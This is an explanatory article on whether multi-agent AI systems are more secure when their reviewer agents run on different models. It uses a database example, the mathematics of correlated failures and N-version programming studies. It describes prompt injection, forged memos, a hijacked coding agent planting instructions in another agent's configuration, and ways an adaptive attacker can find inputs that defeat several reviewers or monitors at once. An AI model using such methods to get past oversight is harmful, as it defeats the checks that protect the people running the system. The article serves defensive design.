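# Diversity and asymmetry among AI agents as a source of security

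## Diverse, identical and unequal agents: the terms and the argument

An AI agent is a language model that performs a role by taking instructions, reading material, using tools such as a search engine or a database, and returning a result. A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that pass messages or work to one another to complete a task. Its builders must decide whether all the agents should run on the same language model, and whether they should all have the same powers and see the same material. Both decisions affect how hard the system is to attack. Computer scientists discussed much the same questions about internet servers and intrusion detectors more than twenty years ago, and a good part of the vocabulary comes from them.

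Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, define an agent as a "role-bound model instance", so two instances of one model in different roles are two agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) adds to the role a set of permitted tools and a trust boundary, which determines which other agents may send it messages. An agent's underlying language model is its backbone model. A system whose agents all share one backbone is a uniform system, and it still counts as multi-agent. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, define such systems by interaction rather than by the number of models. Two separately addressable copies of a model that message each other qualify, but a single participant that plans and then criticises its own plan does not.

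People build multi-agent systems partly because some tasks are too long for a single agent. A forum post, *architecture matters for multi agent security*, also mentions the wish to keep data separate between roles. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reliability argument that a single agent is a single point of failure and a second one can check its work. But *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) warns that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, so testing each one alone does not show that the system is safe.

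### A database and its reviewer

Suppose a company lets agents maintain its production database, the live database of its customers' orders. Requests for changes arrive as tickets, some from staff and some from outside. An orchestrator, the agent that hands out work and decides on the final action, reads a ticket and drafts the change. It then passes the draft to a sub-agent, an agent that does part of the work and reports back. This sub-agent reads the ticket and the supporting documents and returns an approval or an objection. The orchestrator then runs the change or drops it. Only the orchestrator has the password for writing to the database.

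Products already work much like this. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the main agent works inside a sandbox, a closed area that limits the damage it can do. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, the auto-review setting sends its request to a separate reviewer agent, which approves or denies the request and gives its reasons. After a denial, the main agent has instructions to find a safer approach or to stop and ask.

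An attacker who wants a table deleted can use several methods. The best known is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a ticket attachment, in the hope that the agent will follow them as if they came from its owner. Another is a forged record, which contains false information but no instructions, such as a memo in the company's files stating that the security team has approved the deletion. It works if the agent believes it. Wang and Mannby test the two separately, and the distinction matters in practice because a filter that looks for commands will find none in the memo. An attacker may also take full control of one of the agents, which is then called a compromised agent.

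The problem can spread to other agents from any of these starting points. Suppose the sub-agent reads the forged memo and reports that the deletion has been approved. The orchestrator never opened the memo and sees only the reported approval. Yang and colleagues point out that every such exchange can be valid on its own while a summary or handoff drops the origin of the claim, which the later decision needed. The problem can also spread without the agents exchanging messages. *Parallax* (2026) cites a case in which a hijacked coding agent, GitHub Copilot, wrote malicious instructions into the configuration files of another, Claude Code.

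How much diversity helps also depends on the attacker's access. Yang and colleagues distinguish an outsider who controls content or services, a user with an ordinary login, a party that controls one or more of the agents, and a party that controls shared machinery such as the coordinator or the message router. Diversity among reviewers mainly helps against the outsider and the user, and perhaps against someone who controls a single reviewer. It can do little against an attacker who controls the orchestrator and has its password.

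The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. In the database example, the goal is a deleted table, and a sub-agent's mistaken approval is only a step towards it. Some papers define success differently. *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) studies teams of a planner, an executor and a critic, and counts an attack as successful when the critic reports that the plan has drifted or become unsafe. In the database example, this would count an attack that the reviewer caught as a success.

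### Four notions that are easy to confuse

Redundancy means more than one agent doing the same job, whether or not the agents differ. Diversity means difference between agents that do the same job: in model, training, tools or method. The US standards agency NIST, in its guide *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, lists them as separate techniques. Redundancy there provides "multiple protected instances of critical resources", and diversity uses heterogeneity to keep one common flaw from bringing down everything at once. (Usage varies. Engineers often reserve "redundancy" for identical copies, as Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, observe.)

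If a company gives five copies of one model different role prompts, such as security officer, auditor and database engineer, and all five judge the same request, it has redundancy but very little diversity. Agents on the same underlying model share highly similar reasoning ability, according to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026). A different role may change what a copy looks for, but if the model tends to trust official-looking memos, all five copies probably will. If the prompts divide the work, so that one copy checks syntax and another checks permissions, the company loses the redundancy too, because an attacker then has to get past only the copy that checks permissions.

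Two agents fail independently if one's failure leaves the probability of the other's failure unchanged. If they fail together more often than that would imply, their failures are correlated. Littlewood and Strigini complain that people have overused the word "independent". Early writers on fault-tolerant software wrote of "independent" teams producing "independent" versions in the hope that the versions would fail "independently", and only the last of these uses has a formal definition. Working separately does not guarantee independent failure. Two reviewers from different companies are diverse, but they may well fail together if both rely on the same forged memo. Conversely, identical copies in distant buildings fail almost independently when the cause is fire. The ideal pair would do better than independence, with each reviewer catching whatever the other misses.

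Asymmetry is inequality between agents in capability, authority, information or exposure to untrusted content. Two agents can be asymmetric even if they run the same model. For example, a company could give one copy of a model the database password but no access to outside documents, and give another copy the documents but no password. Both copies have the same flaws, but a malicious attachment directly reaches only the one that reads documents. Conversely, two reviewers that run on different models can be equally capable, have the same authority and read the same material, which makes them diverse with little asymmetry.

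### Reliability and security

Most intuitions about second opinions come from reliability, where inputs arrive by chance, whereas in security an opponent chooses them. *Programming Satan's computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) illustrates the difference with two imaginary machines. On Murphy's computer things go wrong at random, and a reliable program has to work despite this (Schneier, 2001, *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*). Satan's computer gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment, because a hostile party can alter the messages at will.

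Suppose the reviewing sub-agent makes one bad decision per thousand ordinary requests because it misjudges one rare type of ticket. An attacker who discovers that type will send nothing else, and the one-in-a-thousand rate is then almost useless for estimating the risk.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability has a place in security, and they seem to be right, though some people conclude otherwise. The attacker acts on purpose but does not know the system fully, and the owner does not know when the next new attack will come or what it will look like. Probability is the tool for dealing with this uncertainty. Deliberate attacks do change the pattern over time, because intruders who find a hole may use it intensively until somebody closes it. Attackers also control the mix of attacks, so an average over last year's mix can mislead.

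They use the internet's root name servers to show how much the value of copies depends on the threat. These thirteen servers sit at the top of the system that turns web names into addresses, and the service is designed to survive if any one of them does. Thirteen sites are an excellent defence against accidental local fires and floods. They also multiply the effort by nearly thirteen for an attacker who must break into each building, and they help if each server has its own well-chosen password. But an attacker who can easily take over other people's computers may be able to flood all thirteen, and one who finds a back door in software that the servers share needs hardly any extra work. In some designs, corrupting a single server might even subvert the whole set, in which case every additional server gives attackers another way in. Copies can therefore help against some attackers, but they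 are not enough on their own.

### Standardise, upgrade or diversify

The company with the database has three broad options.

The developer of a multi-agent system can standardise by running every agent on one backbone model. Wang says that most production systems do this, for cost and simplicity. Claude Code has a similar default. Anthropic's documentation, *Create custom subagents*, says that each sub-agent has its own instructions, tools and permissions, but the main general-purpose helper runs on the parent conversation's model unless the user chooses otherwise. The old worry about standardising is monoculture, a population of systems that share the same component and so the same flaws.

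Liu, Holz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Capability Paradox* that replacing agents with stronger ones can make a team less secure when its sub-agents report to an orchestrator. They dispute the natural assumption that, in such teams, a more capable reviewer is harder to deceive.

A builder can also diversify the reviewers, and Littlewood and Strigini describe degrees of this. The mildest is separation, which keeps the reviewers apart so that one reviewer's error does not affect another's judgement. Forced diversity goes further and makes the reviewers different, for example by taking them from different developers. With tailored diversity, the builder knows where one reviewer is weak and picks another that is strong there. This promises the most, but it requires knowledge that builders may not have.

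The options overlap. Anthropic lets users send tasks to cheaper models such as Haiku, mostly to save money. A large and a small model from one developer are unequal in capability. If they do the same job, they are also nominally diverse, but one has to measure how differently they fail.

### The argument for diversity

Wang puts the case for diversity about as strongly as anyone. *PlanFlip* concerns attacks that corrupt a plan before any agent carries it out, and Wang concludes that different backbone models are a prerequisite for security and that redundancy on a single backbone gives no protection against such attacks. That is a claim of necessity. A more modest version, which is easier to defend and easier to test, has three premises:

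1. Different attacks defeat different agents.
2. An attacker cannot cheaply find one attack that defeats them all.
3. The builder has arranged the system so that one undefeated agent prevents the harm.

If these hold, a mixed system can be more secure than a uniform one, even when the uniform system's parts are individually as good or better. For example, two reviewers might each miss a tenth of all attacks but never miss the same one. If either reviewer can stop a change, this pair lets no attacks through, while two reviewers that both miss the same twentieth of attacks let that twentieth through.

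Each premise can fail while the others hold. Suppose the company adds a second reviewer that runs on another developer's model. If every memo that deceives one reviewer also deceives the other, the new reviewer adds nothing. If one attachment defeats only the old reviewer and one memo defeats only the new one, the agents do have different weaknesses, but the attacker may be able to put both documents in the same ticket. Even if no such combination works, the orchestrator might treat reviews as advice, or go ahead when either reviewer approves, and then the table is deleted despite the undefeated reviewer's objection.

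To test whether different attacks defeat different agents, researchers give several models the same attacks and count how often they fail together. Studies of shared mistakes on ordinary questions and older experiments with separately written programs are also relevant, but the failures they measure are closer to accidents than to the results of deliberate attack. Littlewood and Strigini, writing about intrusion detectors, ask for results by category of attack, since two detectors with the same average performance may miss quite different attacks.

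Measuring the attacker's effort requires another kind of experiment. Researchers measure transfer, which occurs when an attack made for one model also works on another. A harder test uses an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. A mixed system that withstands a fixed list of old attacks may still fail against one designed for the mixture. Researchers need to show only that finding a universal attack takes more effort than beating the uniform system, not that it is impossible.

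Whether one undefeated agent can prevent the harm depends largely on the system's design, and can often be determined from the agents' permissions. It depends on the aggregator, the agent or rule that turns several agents' answers into one. Under a veto rule, an action goes ahead only if every reviewing agent approves it, so a single sound reviewer can prevent the harm, though a compromised one can also block legitimate changes. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), a study of an agent system that combines the outputs of several models, concludes that diversity becomes a defence only under rules that require agreement. But Yang and colleagues warn that agents that share a model or a source can agree without providing independent support.

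The informative experiment for the argument as a whole compares a mixed team with a uniform team of the same size that uses the same rule for combining answers. If researchers instead compare two different reviewers with one reviewer, they cannot tell how much of any improvement came from the differences between the reviewers and how much from adding a second reviewer.

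## How likely it is that two agents fail together

Suppose each of the company's reviewers wrongly approves 10% of the bad requests that reach it, and their failures are independent. If two reviewers each hold a veto, a bad request gets through only when both fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If three reviewers take a majority vote, a bad request gets through when exactly two fail (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7%) or all three do (0.1%), for a total of 2.8%. Two reviewers with vetoes therefore stop more bad requests than three who vote, but they also hold up more good ones.

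Builders who stack several checks often multiply the checks' miss rates to estimate how often all of them will fail together. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this estimate on 560 agent actions that a check should have blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. The estimate was much more accurate for a judge paired with a list of text-matching rules. The judge missed 10.5% of the actions and the rules missed 13.4%, while 1.3% got past both, close to the predicted 1.4%.

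### Why one failure makes another likelier

The standard explanation for such results comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) analyzed what happens when the teams work independently. They defined θ(x) as the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. For an AI agent, θ(x) can stand for the chance that one run fails on x.

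On a given input x, two independently written programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Nobody knows which input will come next, so the overall probability of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the answer under independence. Var(θ) measures how much the difficulty varies from one input to another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all the inputs that actually occur are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. Programs will therefore tend to fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams never exchanged a word. (Knight and Leveson found such joint failures in a 1986 experiment with human programmers, which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus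 (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated with AI agents, with a similar result.)

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, under another 60%, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, yet both land tails 26% of the time rather than 25%. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) explains the same effect with the pumps of an emergency cooling system. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the extreme case, each set of conditions stops either every pump or none, so the spare pump is useless.

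Now take a reviewer, A, that fails with probability 0.55 on a hard tenth of bad requests and 0.05 on the rest. The hard tenth might be the requests that come with an official-looking memo. On average A fails 10% of the time, as before. But two copies of A, run separately, both fail on

0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25%

of random bad requests, over three times the 1% that independence predicts. The extra 2.25 percentage points are the variance of θ.

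The gap can be far wider when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a toy example in which every program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, and the average program fails on 0.58% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs. They actually do so on 0.37%, about a hundred times as often, so adding a second program removes only about a third of the failures. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a distribution in which the average program fails on two inputs in ten thousand. They found that a voting system would need seventeen versions to fail less than once in a billion inputs, compared with five if failures were independent.

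Majority voting among copies of A also makes failure more likely on the hard tenth of bad requests, where A is more likely to be wrong than right. Three copies fail on 57.5% of these requests, compared with 55% for one copy. Over all bad requests, three copies fail 6.4% of the time, rather than the 2.8% expected if they failed independently. Five copies fail 6.0% of the time, and seven fail 6.1%. As more copies are added, the rate climbs back towards 10%, because a very large panel gets nearly every easy request right and nearly every hard one wrong. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one of their examples, in which seven versions did best and adding more made the system worse.

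### Two different reviewers

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods, for instance in different programming languages. Each method has its own θ, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A × θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. It is negative if those inputs tend to be easier than usual for B, and the two agents then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, like the ideal pair in the previous section.

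Let reviewer B be exactly as good as A, with a failure probability of 0.55 on its own hard tenth and 0.05 elsewhere. B's hard tenth, however, consists of different requests, perhaps the ones with long technical scripts. On a fifth of all bad requests, one reviewer fails with probability 0.55 and the other with 0.05. On the remaining four fifths both are at 0.05. The pair fails on

0.2 × 0.55 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.75%

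of random bad requests. That is less than a quarter of the rate for two copies of A, and slightly better than the 1% for independent failures.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini see no way to justify assuming in advance that a real system will have a negative covariance, and they allow that it may be a mathematical curiosity. They do think that different methods will always differ somewhat in which cases they tend to fail on. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative, a mixed pair's joint failure rate is never above the average of the rates for two copies of A and two copies of B. If those two rates are equal, mixing cannot hurt under a veto rule, and it helps if A and B differ even modestly in which cases they tend to fail on. This is why Littlewood and colleagues call the original model of Eckhardt and Lee the most pessimistic case.

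They also point out that two mediocre but dissimilar programs can beat two better ones that are alike. Suppose B were much weaker and failed with probability 0.15 outside its hard tenth, or 19% overall. A and B together would still have a joint failure rate of only 1.7%, about half the rate for two copies of A. B would have to fail on about a third of all bad requests before a second copy of A became the better partner.

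None of this automatically applies to majority voting. Littlewood and colleagues warn that one can construct cases in which three different programs do worse in a vote than three of the same kind. Suppose there are three equally common types of forged document. Reviewer A always falls for types 1 and 2, reviewer B for types 2 and 3, and reviewer C for types 1 and 3. Each type deceives two of the three reviewers, so a majority vote approves every forgery, whereas three copies of A would have stopped type 3. If each of the three different reviewers can veto a document instead, no type gets past all of them.

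### Copying, upgrading and diversifying compared

The company can run two copies of A, pair A with B, or pay for an upgraded A whose failure probability is half as high on every input (0.275 on the hard tenth and 0.025 elsewhere). The comparison assumes in each case that failures are independent once the input is fixed and that either reviewer can stop a change. Two copies of the upgraded model fail together about 0.81% of the time, a quarter as often as two copies of the old one.

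Those figures are for bad requests that arrive at random. An attacker can instead pick the request on which the pair is weakest, so the risk is the highest value of θ_A(x) × θ_B(x) rather than the average. Against two copies of A, the attacker picks a request from the hard tenth and succeeds with probability 0.55², or about 30%. Against A and B, a request that is hard for one is easy for the other, so the attacker's highest probability of success is 0.55 × 0.05, or 2.75%.

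| Pair of reviewers, each with a veto | Random bad request | Request chosen by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of A | 3.25% | 30% |
| A and B, separate hard tenths | 0.75% | 2.75% |
| Two copies of upgraded A | 0.81% | 7.6% |
| A and B, same hard tenth | 3.25% | 30% |

Upgrading and diversifying perform almost equally well on random requests, so a company that tested both on last year's tickets would probably choose by price. But when an attacker chooses the request, the mixed pair is nearly three times as good as the upgraded one. If the attacker can resubmit the same request, each review is a fresh draw, and nobody notices the attempts, the attacker has about an even chance of success after two attempts against two copies of A, nine against the upgraded copies and twenty-five against the mixed pair. With unlimited attempts, the attacker will eventually succeed against any of the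 three pairs.

The mixed pair's advantage depends entirely on how little the two agents' hard tenths overlap. If they coincide, A and B fail together as often as two copies would, even if different companies made them. Partial overlap is more realistic, and the joint failure rate then differs greatly between random requests and requests an attacker chooses. If a share s of A's hard tenth is also hard for B, the joint failure rate on random requests is 0.75% + 2.5% × s. An overlap of a hundredth therefore raises it only from 0.75% to 0.775%, a change that would be hard to detect by testing on random requests. But an attacker who can find a request in that overlap succeeds 30% of the time, the same as against two copies.

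The result for upgrading also depends on the assumption that the upgrade cuts failure rates by the same proportion on all requests. If the new model instead makes no mistakes on the easy nine tenths and is no better on the hard tenth, its average failure rate falls from 10% to 5.5%, which looks like about the same improvement as before. But two copies still fail together on 3.03% of random bad requests and on 30% of the attacker's. Littlewood raised the possibility that, in both hardware and software, making each component more reliable might do little about the failures they share, but found hardly any hard evidence on whether this happens.

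### Effective votes

People who use panels of language models as judges often summarise shared error in one number. If n judges have errors of equal variance and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, then averaging their votes reduces the variance only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes would. With ρ = 0 this gives n, and with ρ = 1 it gives 1. However many judges one adds, the result never exceeds 1/ρ.

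Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. On RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two answers, the average correlation was 0.44. The nine votes therefore counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99, or about two independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not have raised that number above 2.3. People usually expect more from a panel because of Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. Under this theorem, if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right 99.5% of the time. The actual panel was right 92.7% of the time, and the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time.

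A panel worth only a few independent votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, 21 judge configurations had an average correlation of 0.36, which made them worth about 2.6 votes, but the panel outperformed each of its members. The number of votes a panel is worth also depends on what one measures. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth about two votes when each answer was scored as right or wrong. When they measured how well the panel reproduced the spread of opinion among human annotators, the same judges were worth between 2.3 and 3.75 independent human labels, depending on the task.

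The effective number of votes can be badly misleading for security, because it is calculated from a correlation that averages over ordinary requests. Two copies of A have a failure correlation of 0.25 (the variance of θ, 0.0225, divided by 0.1 × 0.9), so nine copies count as three votes. But on a request from the hard tenth, a majority of the nine fails 62% of the time, compared with 55% for a single copy.

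The formula also describes averaging, whereas under a veto rule an action that should be blocked gets through only if every reviewer misses it. For that case, Yang calculates how many independent checks, each failing at the group's typical rate, would let through as much as the real ones do. By this measure, two copies of A count as about 1.5 independent checks, and A with B as about 2.1. When Yang treated only a firm block as a success, two language-model judges counted as 1.2 to 1.4 checks, and a judge with the list of rules as 1.9 to 2.1. A high figure means that the checks fail separately, but each may still fail often. The list of rules, for example, missed 53% of the actions it should have blocked in a cloud and infrastructure set that it was not written for.

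### The price of a veto

So far a failure has meant approving a bad request. Reviewers also refuse good ones, and giving each reviewer a veto hurts the company by making this more common. If two reviewers each wrongly refuse 5% of good requests, independently, both approve a good request with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so 9.75% of good requests are refused. Five such reviewers, each with a veto, would refuse 22.6%. A majority vote among three would refuse only 0.7%, which is the main argument for voting.

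Diversity makes wrongful refusals more common. Two reviewers that each wrongly refuse 5% of legitimate requests refuse 5% between them if they refuse exactly the same ones, and 10% if they never refuse the same one. The differences that stop one memo from deceiving both reviewers may also give the pair more reasons to object to honest work. In a company that handles a thousand legitimate requests a week, somebody has to look at nearly a hundred wrongful refusals instead of the fifty a single reviewer would produce. Whether the added security is worth the extra refusals depends not only on the failure rates but also on how often attacks come and how much damage a deleted table does.

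The simple calculation can also underestimate failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied a stack of seven safeguards around one language model. Based on the safeguards' separate results, the stack should have refused 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%.

### What the models assume, and where an attacker breaks them

The joint failure rates for A and B all assume that the two reviewers fail independently on any given input. Eckhardt and Lee's model has this property because it treats each program as a separate random draw from all the programs that people might write. In their model, a given program always fails on a given input or never does. A language model that gives varying answers to the same prompt is closer to Littlewood's version for hardware, in which the same pump may start today and fail tomorrow under identical conditions.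 If the company runs A so that it always gives the same answer to the same request, a second copy catches nothing the first one misses, and the two fail together on 10% of random bad requests, not 3.25%. The assumption also doesn't hold if one reviewer reads the other's verdict before giving its own, or if both rely on the same faulty search tool.

The results are also averages. Littlewood and colleagues stress that a particular pair may be much better or worse than the average pair of its type, and that multiplying two tested failure rates does not give the failure rate of the system, so the pair itself has to be measured. They add that θ(x) for a given input is almost impossible to estimate for conventional software, because it would take a great many separately written programs. It is easier to estimate for AI agents, because a builder can run the same agent on the same request a thousand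 times and count the failures, but this gives θ only for the requests the builder thought of trying.

The assumption about where inputs come from matters most for security. Eckhardt and Lee assume that each input is drawn independently at random from a fixed distribution. An adaptive attacker chooses every input and learns from each refusal. Choosing the worst existing request, as in the table, is the mildest form of this. An attacker may also write new kinds of requests, such as one that includes both an official-looking memo and a long technical script. If that request is hard for both A and B, the attacker has made the hard tenths overlap, and the 2.75% in the table becomes 30%. The covariance that the company measured last year was correct, but it did not show that this could happen.

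For the same reason, researchers can measure "failing together" under attack in several ways that need not agree. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions: whether an attacker who can prepare a different attack for each safeguard can get the same harmful result past each one, whether two safeguards fail on the same input, and how often an attacker succeeds against the whole system as it runs. The formulas above describe only the second. A yes to the first question does not imply a yes to the second, because each safeguard might catch the document that deceives the other. Knowing how often safeguards fail on the same input is also not enough to predict how the whole system will behave, because safeguards that run in sequence can change what the later ones see. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the results for single safeguards into a prediction for the whole stack, more attacks got through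 than predicted in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

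## N-version programming, with human and with AI programmers

The formulas of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller explain why separately written programs tend to fail together, but they don't give the rate at which real programs do so. Computer scientists have measured this since the 1980s, mostly to test N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978. In this method, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, the document that states what the program must do, without talking to each other. A majority vote among three versions then overrides any mistake that only one of them contains.

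Engineers used N-version programming before anyone had properly tested its main assumption. The Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs for its wing flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish railways turned the signals around Gothenburg red when two programs disagreed. Both systems had a safe state to fall back on, so instead of taking a majority vote, they could rely on one correct program to reveal an error in the other. Some people expected so much from redundancy that they suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

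### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads a set of radar points, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student because a common set might have removed the same faults from all the programs. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 output values differed from those of a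 reference program.

The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the versions had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Using programmers at two universities gave little protection, since all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then involved both universities. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If these two had failed independently at their individual rates, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one.

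About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program had to use. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero and forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not attribute the shared faults to the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

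Their later paper, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), identifies a less obvious cause. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, but apparently different errors also produced correlated failures, because certain inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. Finding different bugs in two programs therefore does not show that they fail on different inputs. Brilliant and her colleagues doubted that minor changes in working conditions would help much, but larger changes may. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 experiment by Cai, Lyu and Vouk as evidence that better training, stable specifications and cleaner procedures can drastically reduce shared failures.

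### Gains without independence

Knight and Leveson concluded that assuming that versions fail independently leads to overestimates of the reliability of N-version programming. They did not conclude that the method fails, but they advised against using it where lives depend on it until more evidence was available. Proponents still attacked the paper, and Knight and Leveson later published a reply complaining of inaccurate statements about what they had done.

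Les Hatton responded in 1997 that even if versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, three ordinary versions with a vote may be more reliable than one excellent version that costs as much as all three (summarised in Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000, *N-version design Versus one Good Version*). The 1986 data give this some support. The average single version failed 698 times in a million tests, and the average three-version majority failed 37 times, a nineteenfold improvement. With independent failures, the same programs would have improved more than six hundredfold, so shared failures removed most of the theoretical gain but still left a large one.

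Hatton's argument also depends on the factor staying the same or growing as the individual versions improve. Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst of the 27 programs one by one to imitate a better development process. The factor first fell to 7 and later rose, unevenly, as high as 92. In a different experiment with twenty versions, it ranged from 2 to 64 and tended to be smaller where the versions were more reliable. They concluded that nobody can predict whether the factor will rise or fall. According to the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), a 2001 analysis by Lui Sha compared spending a fixed development budget on one version with splitting it among several, and found that one reliable version is almost always better.

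### Forty-eight versions by coding agents

Coding agents have made it cheap to produce another version of a small program. Ron and colleagues gave the original 1986 specification, word for word, to five coding tools (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models between them. They asked each model for one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, making 69 attempts. The agents also received fifteen worked examples and a ready-made function for comparing numbers, but no suggested algorithm. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the rest, twelve did not produce the required program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers.

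In the million random tests that followed, 27 of the 48 versions never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115.36 expected if they had failed independently.

That ratio, about 3.7, understates how alike the versions were. Most of the 115 expected coincidences come from the worst version, which failed so often that it would overlap with the others by chance. Without it, the expected number drops to about 30. The observed number would still be at least 419, because versions within each of the three languages failed together on 419 inputs. If the Rust programs had failed independently, fewer than five coincidences would be expected among them.

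Most of this overlap comes from one geometric mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that encloses them. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger when the points form a long, flat triangle. This requirement was hard but unambiguous, so Ron and colleagues seem too generous to the agents when they trace most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification. The researchers did find a real ambiguity in two other conditions, which allow two ways of measuring an angle that agree in exact arithmetic but differ at limited precision. A specification that named the smallest enclosing circle might have prevented the circle mistake, but its author would have had to foresee it.

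Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible triples of versions and had each triple vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single versions to 130.99 for triples, and 11,844 triples (68%) had no observed failures, compared with 56% of single versions. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The gain is real but less impressive than the count of clean triples suggests. Since 27 versions were flawless, 10,296 triples contain at least two flawless members, and the third is outvoted whenever it is wrong. Only the other 1,548 clean triples avoided failure because their members failed on different inputs. The 5,452 triples that did fail did so on 416 inputs on average and never on more than 419, so nearly every triple had either no observed failures or the whole shared fault.

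| | Students, 1986 (Knight and Leveson) | Coding agents, 2026 (Ron and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per version, in a million tests | 698 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Same, expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Mean failures per majority of three | 37 | 131 |

The last row is surprising. The agents' programs were better than the students' on average, yet majorities of three agent programs failed more than three times as often as majorities of three student programs, because the agents' failures were concentrated on the same few hundred inputs. This is a concrete case of better programs making a worse group, but it doesn't support a general comparison between people and AI. Shape of Code points out that human programmers in later experiments also had much lower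 error rates than the 1986 students, and the agent figures rest on one program per combination and one small specification.

### Changing the language, the tool or the model

In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, using different tools or programming languages made faulty versions a little less likely to fail on the same inputs. Among pairs of faulty versions, 65% of those written with the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those written with different tools. The shares were 63% for pairs in the same language and 55% for pairs in different languages. Ron and colleagues did not report the effect of the model separately, and it is hard to isolate because most of the tools ran only one developer's models.

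Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, separated these effects on a much larger set of tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers measured "redundancy effectiveness", which is the gain in reliability from a majority vote divided by the gain expected if the programs failed independently. It was 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five. Single programs solved a problem completely 88% of the time, and voting raised this to 90% with three versions and 91% with five.

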